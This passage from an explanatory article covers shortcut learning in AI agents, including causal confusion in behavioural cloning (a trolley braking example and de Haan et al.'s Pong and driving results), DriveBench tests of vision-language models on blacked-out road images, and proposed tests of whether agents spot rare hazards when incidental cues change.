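These benefits are inferred from how misses arise. Xie and colleagues built the DriveBench tests from DriveLM. They gave the models single images and removed many questions that depended on seeing movement over time, so the benchmark may underestimate a driving system that uses video.

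### How acting creates new cues

Acting can also create shortcuts that have no counterpart in Waterbirds. Suppose the railway trains the trolley by behavioural cloning, in which a model learns to predict what a human expert did in each recorded situation. Staff drive the trolley towards a dummy 200 times. Each run produces 1,000 pictures, and the driver brakes once and keeps braking until the run ends.

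A model that knows the previous action can simply repeat it. This is wrong only when the driver starts to brake, which happens in one picture per run, or 200 of the 200,000 pictures. The model would therefore be 99.9% accurate, but a trolley that it controlled would never start to brake.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the same problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The car is a thought experiment, but the researchers tested the idea in simple control tasks and Atari games.

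Researchers trained identical networks on the same expert demonstrations, with and without information about the previous action. In the games, a small symbol on the screen showed this action. The networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted the expert's held-out actions more accurately but scored fewer points when it played.

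They also reproduce results from an earlier driving simulation by another team, which compared models with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with history predicted human driving better than the model without it, but it drove worse. De Haan and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of causal confusion, but the collision counts varied a great deal, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of the previous action from that of the rest of the car's history.

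Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers that were more accurate on familiar images were usually more accurate on shifted ones too. This pattern can break for agents, because an agent's decisions determine which situations it meets next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

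The remedy is to find out which inputs the expert was responding to. De Haan and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Train one network to act with any combination of its inputs switched off. With 10 inputs there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.
2. Try out different combinations in the task and record how well they do, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the combinations disagree.
3. Keep the combination that best fits the results.

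Trying out combinations on the trolley would mean letting it hit the dummy in some trials. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the state in which each demonstration begins and use the results to decide which inputs to hide from the model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the expert. They tested it on only two simple control tasks. The railway could use the same idea by starting some demonstrations with the brakes already on and the track empty, so that braking no longer always coincides with a person ahead.

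### When a recognition error becomes an accident

A vision-language model can also answer questions about a road without using the picture. In January 2025, Xie and colleagues tested 12 models on questions about traffic, first with normal images and then with completely black ones. These are accuracies, in percent, on three-way questions about how an object was moving, where guessing would give about 33%:

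| Model | Normal images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People scored 93.3% with normal images. The questions included the camera's name and the object's position in the picture, so a model could often make a reasonable guess from the text. Xie and colleagues had already rebalanced the answers, so always choosing the most common one cannot fully explain this success.

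The results show that a plausible answer is poor evidence that a model used the camera. GPT-4o may still use images in some cases, since it may have answered different questions correctly in the two tests. The large drop for Qwen2-VL-72B shows that the problem varies widely between models.

When the researchers mentioned the image damage in the question, many models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not determine the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 13 points on dark images. A driver would probably want a system to report that it cannot see, but an accuracy score counts that as an error.

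DriveBench tests a model's answers rather than its driving, and a wrong answer need not cause a wrong action. If the trolley brakes for any large object on the rails, it will stop for a person even when its classifier labels the person a fallen branch. Recognising the person in only one of five pictures may also be enough for it to stop. Correct recognition does not guarantee a safe action either, as the crash in Tempe illustrated.

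An agent's errors can also build up over time. If each decision has a 1% chance of leading to a situation unlike anything in the agent's training data, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A classifier that labels 100 separate photographs with a 1% error rate makes about one mistake, and that mistake does not make the next photograph harder to label.

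None of these studies tested whether an agent recognises a rare hazard when an incidental cue changes. Researchers could train a household robot on staged kitchen fires that always involve a red pan, then test it with a black one. For a driving agent, they could change the clothes of a person lying in the road. For a computer-use agent, they could pair every destructive command in training with a red warning box, then test it on a plain grey button that deletes a shared folder and on a red box around something harmless.

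These tests would have to keep hazards rare, let the agent look again, and record both what it did and what it reported. In some runs, researchers would also have to give the agent the correct label. If it still drove on or pressed the button, the error would be in its choice of action.

### Which findings carry over

The evidence from agents supports the basic idea of shortcut learning more strongly than it supports any prediction about how often agents will miss rare hazards:

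| Finding from image classifiers | Status in agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models can rely on a cue that goes with the right answer in training | Repeated | A robot arm followed the camera viewpoint instead of the instruction, as Xing and colleagues found |
| Good results on held-out data can hide a shortcut | Repeated | Policies in games and control tasks predicted the expert well but performed badly, as de Haan and colleagues found |
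| Examples that break the link with a cue reduce reliance on it | Repeated in a small test | The third object filmed from both cameras helped the robot arm |
| Objects are harder to recognise outside their usual context | Repeated in vision-language models, assumed for agents built on them | Hosseini and colleagues tested answers about photographs |
| Having few examples of a hazard makes shortcuts more likely | Assumed | The robot and game experiments had no rare hazard class |
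| Methods that improve worst-group accuracy will also protect rare groups in a new task | Assumed | Bell and colleagues found that rankings differ even between image benchmarks |
| The miss rate on single images predicts how often a system fails to respond | Assumed | Repeated looks, other safeguards and later errors could all change the rate |
| Better accuracy on familiar data goes with better performance after a shift | Failed in Pong and in a driving simulation | Models that predicted the expert better performed worse |
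| More varied training images weaken a shortcut | Failed in one simulated robot task | Giving every task its own viewpoint created new cues |
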